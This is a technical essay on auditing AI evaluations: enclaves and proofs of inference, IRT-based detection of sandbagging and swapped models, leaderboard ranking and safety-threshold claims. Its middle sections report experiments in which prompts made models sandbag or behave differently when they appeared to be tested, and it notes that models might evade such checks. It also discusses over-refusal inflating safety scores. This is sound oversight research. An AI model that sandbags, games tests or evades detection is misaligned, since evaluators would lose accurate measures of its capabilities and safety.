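**Trusted hardware.** A secure enclave is an isolated environment on a processor. It encrypts its memory so that the machine's owner can't read it, and it signs a hash of the software it is running. The developer loads the model and the evaluator loads the questions, and neither sees the other's files. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a version that signs a statement tying the result to hashes of the model, the audit code and the dataset. The statement goes into a public log.

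Their prototype was expensive because the enclave had no GPU. Running a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B in the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The same compressed model cost $2.61 on the same number of processor cores outside the enclave, and the uncompressed model cost $0.12 on a GPU. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one.

Trask and colleagues have since tested a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on secret AILuminate prompts inside an enclave with an Nvidia H100 GPU. Staff at AVERI, an outside evaluation institute, encrypted the prompts and graded the outputs. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5% and say that legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a clear delay for users and lower throughput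 on the same kind of GPU, and advises measuring the overhead for each model instead of assuming a fixed figure.

The guarantee depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not working together to break it. In the pilot, Google owned the model, supplied the cloud and ran the service that signed and verified the enclave's report. AVERI also accepted that it could not inspect some of Google's code. The pilot protected the questions better than an API would, but it still required trust in Google.

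With **proofs of inference**, the developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights and attaches to each answer a mathematical proof that those weights produced it. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights. Generating these proofs was still very slow in 2024. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) reports taking 46 minutes to prove one inference by a language model with 250,000 parameters. Another system from that year, zkLLM, could handle a 13-billion-parameter model, but *DiFR* (2025) cites 803 seconds for a single forward pass, which produces one token, and calls the computational overhead prohibitive.

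The cost of these proofs has fallen sharply. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a 4,096-token sequence from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, at a cost of 6.4 cents. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. At that price, proofs would cost about $4.50 for a 70-item adaptive test and $67 for all 1,045 WinoGrande items. Shorter answers would lower both figures. Adaptive testing may therefore make proofs affordable when proving a full benchmark would be too expensive.

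Sable has two drawbacks for this purpose. Its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. It also proves the output of a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, rather than the output of the original. For the 32-billion-parameter model, this version's most probable next token matched the original's in 86.3% of positions. For two related models, the whole-number versions' MMLU and GSM8K scores were within 1.7 points of the originals' scores.

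Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights and, according to Solberg, has proved outputs of a 400-billion-parameter model. Each proof covers one token by default, which would be enough for a single-letter multiple-choice answer. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), proving on one GPU takes 71 to 93 times as long as processing the prompt on an eight-GPU server.

Checking a random sample of the computation is faster than proving all of it. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), committing to a whole computation took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof with zkLLM took 388 seconds. Song's system also uses sampling and leaves the developer's normal software unchanged. But with its default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. The system may work well for its intended purpose, which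 is to catch providers that save money by running a cheaper model. A test score needs a stricter check because a multiple-choice mark can depend on one token.

| Method | What an auditor can confirm | What readers still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Custodian | Whatever the custodian agrees to show | The custodian's honesty and security |
| Delayed release | Answer keys and marks, after the delay | The custodian until then |
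| Commitment | That the bank has not changed | The quality of the bank and the run itself |
| Trusted hardware | Which model, code and questions gave the result | The chip maker and the cloud provider |
| Proof of inference | That the committed weights gave the answers | The choice of items and the marking, unless the proof covers them |

None of these methods alone shows how many times a developer ran the test. A developer could run it five times in an enclave and publish only the best score. Whoever rents the enclave can also switch it off mid-run, so the public log should record the start of each run as well as its result.

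### Whether the tested model is the one named

Even a perfect audit record may describe the wrong model. A developer could submit a special version for testing, a provider could change the model behind an API, or the model could behave differently when its inputs look like a test. An auditor who has the weights can run the model and compare its answers with the record, but an auditor with only API access has to rely on the answers the API returns.

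*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes three tests for this situation. Rivera and colleagues tried the first two on sandbagging. The term usually means deliberately underperforming on a test, but in their experiment a system prompt made models look safer than normal by telling them that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some prompts applied this instruction to every question (uniform sandbagging), others only to the harm category where the model was weakest (targeted), and others only when a certain phrase appeared (triggered).

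The first test, person-fit, asks whether the pattern of answers is plausible for a model of the estimated ability. A model that fails easy items and passes hard ones is suspicious even if its total score is ordinary. The usual statistic starts from the log-likelihood of the answers,

l = Σ [u ln P + (1 − u) ln(1 − P)]

and compares it with the value that the IRT model predicts:

l_z = (l − expected l) / (standard deviation of l)

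A strongly negative l_z means an improbable pattern of answers. The statistician Tom Snijders showed in 2001 that l_z doesn't follow a standard normal distribution when the ability is an estimate, as *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) recounts. Many users have assumed that it does. Rivera and colleagues avoided this assumption by setting their threshold to flag 10% of 171 ordinary models. That threshold was −0.87, while the normal distribution would have given −1.28.

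On 196 HarmBench items, person-fit flagged 90% of the targeted runs and 97% of the triggered ones. It flagged only 35% of the uniform runs, because a model that is more cautious everywhere looks like an ordinary model with a higher score. These rates come from about 30 runs of each kind.

The second test, ability shift, compares a new estimate from 40 items with the model's earlier score. It flagged 84% of the uniform runs, which had moved the ability by a median of 1.69. Targeted and triggered sandbagging moved it by only 0.24 to 0.35. Together, the two tests caught 94% to 97% of each kind of run. The combined false-positive rate is at least person-fit's 10%, and higher if ability shift flags any honest models that person-fit doesn't.

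When cheating is rare, a 10% false-positive rate can make most flags false. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models sandbag selectively and person-fit catches 90% of them. It will flag 45 of those and about 95 honest models, so about two-thirds of the flags are false. A flag justifies reading the model's outputs and running more tests, but it is far too weak to support an accusation.

The third test, the response fingerprint, compares a model's answers with stored answers from the claimed model on the same items. It can separate models whose abilities are too close for the second test. Of 8,911 pairs of models, 41 had abilities that a 40-item test could not tell apart on any benchmark, but those pairs still disagreed on a median of 1,052 items across the whole suite. When Rivera and colleagues collected answers from 16 API endpoints again, on 500 items each, the fingerprints correctly identified 13 of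 14 distinct models, though with so few models the true success rate could be as low as 66%. The fingerprints failed to separate two catalogue entries that seem to be the same model under different names.

Any fingerprint threshold has to allow for the model's normal variation between runs, which depends heavily on the grader. A match shows only that the endpoint behaves like the earlier one, and a provider can change a model for legitimate reasons. A model trained to avoid detection could also be much harder to catch with any of the three tests. Rivera and colleagues acknowledge this limit for their own results, since they used prompts to produce the sandbagging.

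### Person-fit in a short adaptive test

The person-fit results come from a fixed set of items with a wide range of difficulty. An adaptive test removes most of that range. If every item has a 50% chance of success, all patterns of answers are equally probable, so l_z can't be used to distinguish them. It is also undefined in this case, because it divides by a standard deviation that is zero.

Real adaptive tests come close to this case. Failing an item with a 95% chance of success lowers l by 2.94 compared with passing it. For an item near the model's own level, with a 60% chance of success, the difference is only 0.41, about one-seventh as much. A test of 40 such items also has far fewer answers than the 196 in the HarmBench experiment. Rivera and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their experiment with 100 items, but those were a subsample of the fixed set, so the results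 may not apply to adaptively selected items.

An auditor shouldn't reuse the −0.87 threshold on an adaptive test. Simulating honest models with the same items, selection rule and stopping rule would give a suitable threshold and show how much statistical power is left, which I expect is little.

Other checks suit adaptive tests better. One is to compare the marks in each topic with the predicted chances. If a model has a predicted 50% chance of passing each of eight items in a harm category, the probability that it passes all eight is about 0.4%. An auditor who looks at many categories will still find some such results by luck. Psychometricians also use cumulative sums, a method from industrial quality control that adds up the residuals in the order of the items. A total that drifts far from zero suggests the test-taker's behaviour changed partway through.

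The publisher can also restore some of the lost range by adding easy and hard items that don't count towards the score. An ordinary model with a 95% chance of passing each of 20 easy items fails one on average, and fails four or more only 1.6% of the time. Hard items test for the opposite pattern, since a model that feigns caution will pass some that it should fail.

Fingerprints need a similar addition, because two adaptive runs may share few items. A publisher that wants to check later whether an endpoint has changed should give every model the same secret set of items alongside the adaptive test and store the full answers. Rivera and colleagues used 500 items per endpoint, which would cost several times as much as the adaptive test.

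## Deciding whether to rank models on a leaderboard

Evaluators disagree about whether it is fair to rank two models that answered different questions, even when an audit has confirmed that their adaptive scores are genuine.

### Same questions or equal precision

One side holds that a leaderboard is fair only if every model answers the same questions. Anyone with the item scores can then compare two models question by question, without relying on calibrated item parameters. Suppose one model got 15 items right that the other missed, and the other got only 4 right that the first missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 2% of the time.

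Shared questions also make the comparison more precise. If two models each get about 70% right on separate random draws of 400 items, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 3.2 percentage points. It falls to 1.9 points if both models answer the same 400 items and their marks differ on 15% of them. Separate draws would need 2.8 times as many items to match that precision. An adaptive test recovers some of it by accounting for item difficulty, but only to the extent that the difficulties are calibrated correctly.

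The other side replies that a fixed form measures some models much better than others. A form of 40 items with a = 1 and difficulty 0 gives a model of ability 0 a standard error of 0.32, but a model of ability 3 gets 0.74. Forty items at each model's own level would give both 0.32. On this view, equal treatment means an equal margin of error, and whoever sets the difficulty of a fixed form also decides whose scores will be vague. (Equity in human testing is a different demand, since it concerns one test-taker's choice between two tests.)

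This argument is most persuasive for saturated benchmarks. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fitted the 2PL to six safety benchmarks. On one of them, Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 adversarial dialogues, 67 of 77 models gave safe answers more than 95% of the time. These 67 models have nearly the same raw scores, but their estimated abilities range from 1.19 to 6.06.

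Ability estimates near the top of the scale are less certain than they look. A model that is safe 99.9% of the time failed about one item in 1,000, so its estimated ability depends heavily on that one answer and on the prior. An adaptive test can't measure these models as precisely as weaker ones unless someone writes harder items.

Whether ranked models should all answer the same questions depends more on how widely they range in ability than on principle. If they are close in ability, a single test pitched at their level measures all of them well, and the stronger argument is for using the same questions. If they range from small open models to frontier models, no single short test suits them all.

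### Four ways to choose the questions

| Design | Cost per new model | Main source of error | Basis for comparing two models | Needed to check a score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark | Every item | Faulty items and run-to-run variation | Same items | Answers and keys |
| Random subset | Usually hundreds of items | Luck of the draw, which a standard formula gives | Same items, if all models share one draw | Answers, keys and the seed of the draw |
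| Chosen fixed subset | Tens of items | Items that worked on old models may fail on new ones | Same items | Answers, keys and the data behind the choice |
| Adaptive test | Tens of items | Calibration errors | The fitted scale | The full audit record |

The last two designs also need a calibration cohort, which a leaderboard with archived answers already has. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) put the break-even point at about 70 models per dataset in the experiments described below, from *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*.

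Spagliardi and colleagues compared the three shorter designs with the full benchmark. They held out ten models at a time, calibrated on the rest, and averaged the results over 70 to 100 random splits. The table shows the rank correlation between each short test and the full benchmark, mostly at the first length where the adaptive test reached 0.90. The adaptive test never reached 0.90 on SafetyBench, so that row uses the length at which the search stopped. They built the fixed subset one item at a time, each time adding the item that most reduced the calibration models' total standard error.

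| Benchmark | Full length | Items used | Adaptive | Chosen fixed subset | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

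The AIR-Bench result is remarkable, but six items are too few for a leaderboard. Six right-or-wrong answers can produce at most 64 different scores, so a ranking of all 82 models in the study would contain exact ties. Six items also cover very few of the benchmark's 314 risk categories. At 38 items, a length publishers might be comfortable with, the adaptive test reached 0.94, the fixed subset 0.95 and a random draw 0.93.

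On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test covering seven safety categories, a random draw of about 556 items reached 0.90, while the adaptive test was still at 0.82 after more than 3,000. The adaptive test probably did worse because it was calibrated on too few models. The study had only 29 SafetyBench models, and holding out ten left 19, which is so few that the estimated discriminations are mostly noise. Poor coverage may also contribute, since a fixed subset drawn evenly from four difficulty bands reached 0.91.

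A larger cohort doesn't remove the crossover. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, with 192 models, random selection caught up with the adaptive test by 50 items on five of the eight benchmarks. The adaptive test kept its lead longer on a composite of all eight. Its error was 22% lower than random selection's at 25 items, but random selection caught up at about 55 items, and the two were hard to tell apart beyond 100.

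Adaptive selection mainly helps below about 50 items per benchmark, at least for models like those in the cohort. A leaderboard that can run a few hundred items per model gains little ranking accuracy from it and loses the ability to compare models item by item.

Spagliardi and colleagues recommend adaptive tests when efficiency and accurate ranking matter most, and fixed subsets when comparability and simplicity do. In their results, the fixed subset is at most slightly worse, never more than 0.05 behind the adaptive test.

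The main argument against a chosen fixed subset comes from Balkır and colleagues. They calibrated on 14 models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, then ranked three models from other families on nine combinations of dataset and scoring metric. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The fixed subset ranked the models perfectly on five combinations, but on both TruthfulQA metrics it put more pairs in the wrong order than in the right order (τ = −0.27 and −0.33), while the adaptive test scored 0.57 and 0.87. Across all nine combinations, τ averaged 0.76 for the adaptive test, 0.63 for the fixed subset and 0.58 for random items.

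Three models form only three pairs, so one reversal changes τ by 0.67, and the exact figures deserve little weight. The failure is still worrying because it can't be detected from the fixed subset's scores. Prediction methods that learned only from weaker models failed on stronger ones in a similar way. A random subset avoids this problem because its items weren't chosen to suit the old models.

### What a rank correlation hides

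A correlation of 0.91 sounds close to perfect, but a leaderboard's readers care most about the first few places. Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is how many places each model moved. Spagliardi and colleagues held out ten models, so the denominator is 990. Suppose the short test swaps first with second, third with fourth, and so on down the list. Every model is then in the wrong place, yet Σd² is only 10 and ρ is 0.94. If the best model drops to fourth and the next three each move up one, ρ is 0.93.

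The longer the list, the less a reordering at the top lowers Spearman's ρ. With 100 models, completely reversing the top ten leaves ρ at 0.998. A correlation over a large pool of models, most of them far apart, is therefore almost no evidence about which model is first.

Kendall's τ is easier to interpret, because (1 − τ)/2 is the share of model pairs that the short test and the full benchmark order differently. A τ of 0.75 means that they disagree on one pair in eight. But τ combines pairs that are easy to order with pairs that are hard to order. A publisher should also report how often the short test agrees with the full benchmark on close pairs, for example those less than two percentage points apart, and how often it picks the same top model. For pairs that close, the full benchmark's order may be due to chance or may depend on items that favour one model family.

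### Reporting ties

Balkır and colleagues built their test around the comparison of models. Given two ability estimates with their standard errors, the confidence that model i is better than model j is

P(θᵢ > θⱼ) = Φ((θᵢ − θⱼ) / √(SEᵢ² + SEⱼ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Each model first answers at least ten items. The algorithm then ranks the models, finds the neighbouring pairs whose order is still uncertain, and gives the next item to a model from one of those pairs. It favours the model with the larger standard error and the lower cost per item. Testing ends when every neighbouring pair is clear at the 95% level, which means a confidence above 97.5% in one direction, or when the budget runs out. Any pair that is still unclear counts as a tie.

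The team tested this on summarisation, translation, question answering and the detection of personal data, with four held-out models at a time and a budget worth 20 items per model. These tasks have graded scores instead of right and wrong answers, so the team replaced the usual IRT likelihood with a normal distribution whose spread shrinks near 0 and 1. When the algorithm declared one model better, it agreed with the full evaluation 99% of the time. Stopping early used 32% fewer items than giving every model as many as the most-tested one received, and it lowered τ by only 0.03.

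To reach that accuracy, the algorithm marked 51% of pairs as tied, while the full evaluation found ties in 26%. It found 94% of the real ties, but on average only 45% of the ties it marked were real. A leaderboard should therefore label such pairs "not separated" and avoid suggesting that the models are equally good.

Ties also don't divide models into clearly separate groups. In the table, all four models have a standard error of 0.1, so a difference between two models has to exceed 0.28 to be statistically significant at the 95% level.

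| Model | Ability | Confidence in its lead over the next model | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1.50 | 86% | 1–2 |
| X | 1.35 | 86% | 1–3 |
| Y | 1.20 | 99.8% | 2–3 |
| Z | 0.80 | | 4 |

If model W is clearly ahead of model Y, but model X is not clearly separated from either, a range of possible ranks for each model describes the results correctly, while a single "tied for first" group does not. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models clearly above it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number clearly below it.

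Readers who treat overlapping intervals as ties will see too many ties. The 95% intervals of W (1.30 to 1.70) and Y (1.00 to 1.40) overlap, although the difference between them passes the test. The leaderboard should publish the pairwise results as well as the intervals.

Making many comparisons produces some false leads. Balkır and colleagues note that their rule controls the error for each pair separately, and they put the chance of at least one wrong ordering among five equally good models at about 18%. Holm's correction guards against this by setting a stricter threshold when there are more comparisons. Applying it to all six pairs in the table removes W's lead over Y, so the top three models all have possible ranks 1 to 3. The algorithm also rechecks each pair as new answers arrive, which makes false leads more likely. The 99% figure suggests that rechecking did little harm in their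 data, but a publisher who uses such a rule should test it on simulated models of equal ability.

### Models that took different benchmarks

Many leaderboards compare models with even less overlap than an adaptive test provides, because developers report different benchmarks and evaluators can't afford to run them all. These leaderboards usually average whatever scores exist. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated the effect of this averaging. In one scenario, eight security products faced different mixes of six attack types, with a third of the product-attack combinations missing. A weak product faced only easy attacks, while the strongest faced mostly hard ones. The ranking by plain averages had a correlation of 0.81 with the true order, while a 2PL fit recovered the true order exactly.

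Across 150 combinations of missing data and difficulty gaps, the 2PL never averaged below 0.993. This is weak evidence of how well it would work on real benchmarks, because Kang generated the data from a 2PL and, in the four main scenarios, gave every tested combination hundreds of trials. Real benchmarks have neither advantage. The failure of averaging is more general, because whenever weak models tend to take easy tests, their averages overstate their ability, and more data on the same tests doesn't correct this.

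The best-known public scale for this situation is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which applies the 2PL curve to whole benchmarks instead of single items. The curve gives a model's expected score on a benchmark from the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty and slope. Scores from models that took two benchmarks show which one is harder, so a model that took only one of them can be placed on the same scale. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible scores were missing. By late 2026, Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* listed 59 benchmarks and 264 models.

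This works only if the benchmarks share enough models. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index, because a score near 0 or 100% gives little information about how the model compares with others.

#### Anchors and refits

Like any ability scale, the index needs a zero and a unit. The 2025 paper set both by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index instead fixes the scores of two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. By definition, these two scores carry no margin of error. The interval for any other model shows how precisely the index can place it on the scale that the two define.

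All the scores come from one joint fit, so new results can change a model's score even when its own data have not changed. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns of this and says that the two anchor values may also be revised. For example, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which is 44 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the two anchor models. Suppose a refit finds that the raw gap between the anchor models is 5% larger than before. The index still sets that gap at 20 points, so Fable 5.2's lead shrinks from 44 points to 41.9 and its score drops to about 172. The newest models move the most because their scores are furthest outside the anchors.

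Changes of method can also move scores. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, announced a new statistical fit with better-justified uncertainty estimates. The fit can't handle scores of exactly 0 or 100%, so Epoch AI replaces them with 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objected to this choice within days of Fable 5.2's record. The choice could matter because, near 100%, a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in capability. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, an expected score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.99% corresponds to 44 points.

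The published intervals are more useful than the ranks. Epoch AI gives o3 a score of 147.1 (90% interval 145.3 to 148.5) and the previous record holder, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3). If the two errors were independent, the confidence that o3 is ahead would be about 92%, below the 97.5% that Balkır and colleagues require. Errors from a joint fit are not independent, so Epoch AI could estimate this confidence better by counting how often o3 comes out ahead across the fit's plausible sets of parameters.

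#### Weights that nobody chose

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty roughly doubles its weight in their fit, even though no model has answered a new question. Fitting an IRT model to individual items avoids this, because each answer enters the fit once however the questions are grouped into benchmarks.

The current index includes FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 and Tier 4 as separate benchmarks, which gives that project more weight than a single pooled score would. When a model has results on both the old and the corrected version of a FrontierMath benchmark, the index counts only the corrected one, so the revision doesn't add weight. The index also takes each model's highest score across settings such as thinking effort and hosting provider. This favours models with more runs, for the same reason that the best of several adaptive scores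 is too high.

The mix of benchmarks can determine which model ranks first. Lee (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported an overall score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A few more coding benchmarks might have put Fable 5.1 first overall. An adaptive test has the same problem if its selection rule ignores content, and the mix can then also differ between models.

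A model can also rank first and still not be good enough for a given job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the top two on the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

### An anchor set plus an adaptive part

A publisher can combine common questions with equal precision. Every model first answers the same block of items, called an anchor set, and then takes an adaptive part that brings its standard error down to the same target for all models.

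Suppose the anchor set has 60 items with a = 1, spread evenly over difficulties from −3 to 3, and the target is a standard error of 0.25. The anchor set alone gives a standard error of 0.33 for a model of ability 0 and 0.45 for a model of ability 3. To reach the target, the first model needs 28 more well-matched adaptive items and the second needs 44, for totals of 88 and 104. A purely adaptive test would need 64 for each. Using the anchor set therefore raises the total by 24 to 40 items per model, which is small compared with a benchmark of several thousand items.

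Those anchor items let readers compare any two models on identical questions without trusting the calibration. The publisher can also estimate each model's ability from the anchor set alone and from the adaptive part alone. For one model near the middle of the scale, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.5, so only a very large gap would stand out. Averaged over 30 models, the standard error is about 0.09, which is small enough to detect the adaptive part drifting away from the anchors.

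Habba and colleagues' preference for representative anchors applies here too. Drawing them at random within bands of topic and difficulty also protects against the failure that Balkır and colleagues found in unseen families. The weakness of an anchor set is that it can leak, because every developer whose model runs through its own API receives the same 60 questions. The publisher should keep the anchors secret, replace some of them regularly, and check whether new models do better on old anchors than on fresh ones.

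The following rules would keep such a leaderboard readable over time.

1. Freeze the item parameters, anchor set, prompts, grader and stopping rule for each edition, for example for six months. Adding a model then can't change anyone else's score.
2. Print the edition beside every score. A correction to an answer key gets a minor version number, and the publisher rescores every model that received the item on the same day. Any other change to the frozen parts waits for the next edition.
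3. Carry about four-fifths of the anchor set into the next edition. Run the new anchors on every listed model that is still available, and use the shared anchors to link the two scales.
4. Rescore all the stored answers with the new parameters, publish the old and new scores side by side for one edition, and keep the old table online.
5. Mark withdrawn models as not retested, and include the linking error in their intervals.
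6. Sort by ability if readers want a sorted list, but print the range of possible ranks where the rank would normally go. If the top five models all have the range 1 to 5, announce no winner until more items separate them.

The developer of the top-listed model will dislike the sixth rule, but the rule helps the publisher decide how to spend its remaining budget. Giving a few dozen more items to two models with close scores will improve the ranking more than spreading those items across the whole list.

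## Deciding whether a score can support a safety claim

Misranking a model on a leaderboard does limited damage, but safety scores also inform release decisions. The same adaptive score may be good evidence for one safety claim and nearly worthless for another. Four kinds of safety claims are common.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What an adaptive score offers |
|---|---|---|
| Model X is safer than Model Y | One stated meaning of "safer", and a gap larger than its error | A comparison on one ability at a time |
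| X is below a capability threshold | A threshold tied to real harm, a serious effort to bring out the capability, and an upper bound below the threshold | An estimate of the level |
| X almost never does a given harmful thing | Hundreds or thousands of random prompts, and a deliberate search for failures | Very little |
| X has changed since its last test | The same item bank, settings and grader, and a shift larger than the noise | An early warning |

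### Whether one model is safer than another

A safety ranking assumes that safety is a single property. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested this assumption by estimating each model's ability separately on eight benchmarks and looking for a smaller number of factors behind them. The analysis used the 134 of the paper's 192 models with complete results. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%.

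Rivera and colleagues call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness is almost uncorrelated with truthfulness (0.01) but correlates with contextual harm at 0.65. A check on the individual items supported two or three factors, depending on the criterion, so we can be confident only that there are at least two.

OR-Bench-Hard penalizes over-refusal, while HarmBench rewards refusing harmful requests. A model can raise its average safety score by refusing more of everything. For example, if it gains 4 points on each of five benchmarks that reward refusal, loses 15 on OR-Bench-Hard, and scores the same on the other two, its average over all eight rises by 0.6 points, though it may be no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

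Adaptive testing can't fix a badly defined average, and a short test can recover a score very well even when that score doesn't measure safety. Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench, OR-Bench-Hard and SORRY-Bench, another refusal benchmark, and tried to recover the resulting ranking from 25 adaptive items. The correlation was 0.79. It rose to 0.96 when they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores so that refusing counted in a model's favour on all three benchmarks. But the reversed average measures strictness, so a model that refused every request would rank first.

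An adaptive score can support only a narrow claim, for example that model X refuses harmful requests more reliably than model Y. The publisher should print the over-refusal score beside the adaptive score.

### When nearly every answer is safe

Part of the spread that Spagliardi and colleagues found among the 67 safest models on Anthropic Red Team, from 1.19 to 6.06, reflects real differences in safety. Over a million similar prompts, a model that scores 95.7% would give about 43,000 unsafe answers, while one that scores 99.9% would give about 1,000. Readers can miss this difference if they compare only the safe answers.

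A single answer also changes the ability estimate more near the top of the scale. If every item had a = 1 and the same difficulty, avoiding one failure would raise the estimate by about 0.02 for a model with 43 failures and by 0.69 for a model with two. Here a language model judged the answers, and an answer counted as safe only if the judge put it in the highest safety category. One borderline judgement can therefore change a top model's estimate by more than half a unit.

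The prior also causes a problem when converting these abilities back into failure rates. With a standard normal prior and a = 1, the fitted curves at the estimated ability θ predict θ more failures than the model had. For a model with one failure and an estimated ability of 6.06, they predict about seven failures.

Gaps of several units between these models' ability estimates therefore reflect practical differences, at least on prompts like these. Among the highest-scoring models, a gap of less than about one unit may come from one or two answers, and reading those answers is more useful than comparing the estimates.

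### Whether a model is below a capability threshold

Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, have to make threshold claims. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code asks them to define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.

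A high rank correlation is no evidence for this claim. Adding 1.0 to every model's ability would leave the ranking unchanged but could move all of them across a threshold. Spagliardi and colleagues judged their short tests only by rank correlation with the full benchmark. Rivera and colleagues also measured errors in the predicted scores, which is more relevant. Their 25-item truthfulness test predicted full TruthfulQA scores with a typical error of 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1. But they measured this error on held-out models from the same cohort, and a threshold claim often concerns a model stronger than those in the cohort.

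Suppose the threshold is an ability of 2.0 and a model scores 1.5 with a stated standard error of 0.2. The one-sided 95% upper bound is 1.5 + 1.645 × 0.2 = 1.83, so the claim seems to hold. If the true standard error is 0.29, as in the earlier example of overestimated discriminations, the bound is 1.98, which leaves almost no room for any other error.

Poor elicitation, meaning a failure to bring out what the model can do, could easily hide a difference that large. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran maths benchmarks with a prompt supplied by the Chinese developer Z.ai. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), scores were 5–10% lower without it. If all the items have a = 1 and equal difficulty, a drop from 97% to 90% lowers the estimated ability by 1.28, more than twice the distance between 1.5 and 2.0.

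Good elicitation can conflict with calibration. *Best Practice* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK, Japan and the EU. It advises evaluators to grade all outputs in the same way, but to adapt the prompt to each model when measuring what it is capable of. But the item parameters describe answers to the prompts used in calibration. If a better prompt helps equally on every item, it raises the ability estimate, as it should. A search tool, however, helps on some items and not on others, which makes the calibrated difficulties wrong for that model.

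The same guidance tells evaluators to tune prompts on items they don't use for the final result. A publisher of an adaptive test should therefore reserve part of the item bank for tuning and never draw scored items from that part.

A score measured with system-level safeguards off can't support a claim about the model with them on, or vice versa. CAISI tested the capabilities of the closed US models with these safeguards off and ran its safeguard tests with them on.

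To support a safety claim, a publisher can also choose items near the claim's threshold instead of near the model's estimated ability. If the model is at 1.5 and the threshold is 2.0, an item with discrimination a = 1 and difficulty 2.0 gives 0.235 of information, compared with 0.25 for a perfectly matched item. This loses 6% of the information but shows how the model does on tasks at the threshold. Showing that an ability of 2.0 corresponds to a real danger still requires evidence from outside the item bank.

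### Whether a model almost never does something

Suppose a model gives no harmful answer to n prompts drawn at random. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Random prompts, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 400 | 0.75% |
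| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Rivera and colleagues used about ten adaptive items to reproduce the rankings on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 and at 97% to 99% lower cost. But a model that passes ten random prompts could still fail on one in four. Ranking models is much easier than estimating how often they fail, because it only requires their order. Three models that fail on 30%, 3% and 0.3% of prompts have the same ranking as three that fail on 3%, 0.3% and 0.03%.

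The formula doesn't apply to adaptively chosen prompts because they are not a random sample. The failure rate then has to be calculated from the ability estimate, as a converted percentage is, so any bound on it depends on the fitted curves.

This claim depends most on the part of those curves that is least reliable, the failure rates of strong models on easy items. For a model of ability 3 and an item with a = 1 and a difficulty of −3, the 2PL predicts a failure rate of 0.25%. If the true curve levels off at 98% instead of 100%, the failure rate is 2.2%, about nine times as high. An adaptive test would almost never give this item to this model, so the model's answers couldn't show which curve is right. The cohort's answers may not settle the question either. Jiang and colleagues point out that AI calibrations have fewer test-takers and far more items than the human data that the standard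 IRT tools were developed for.

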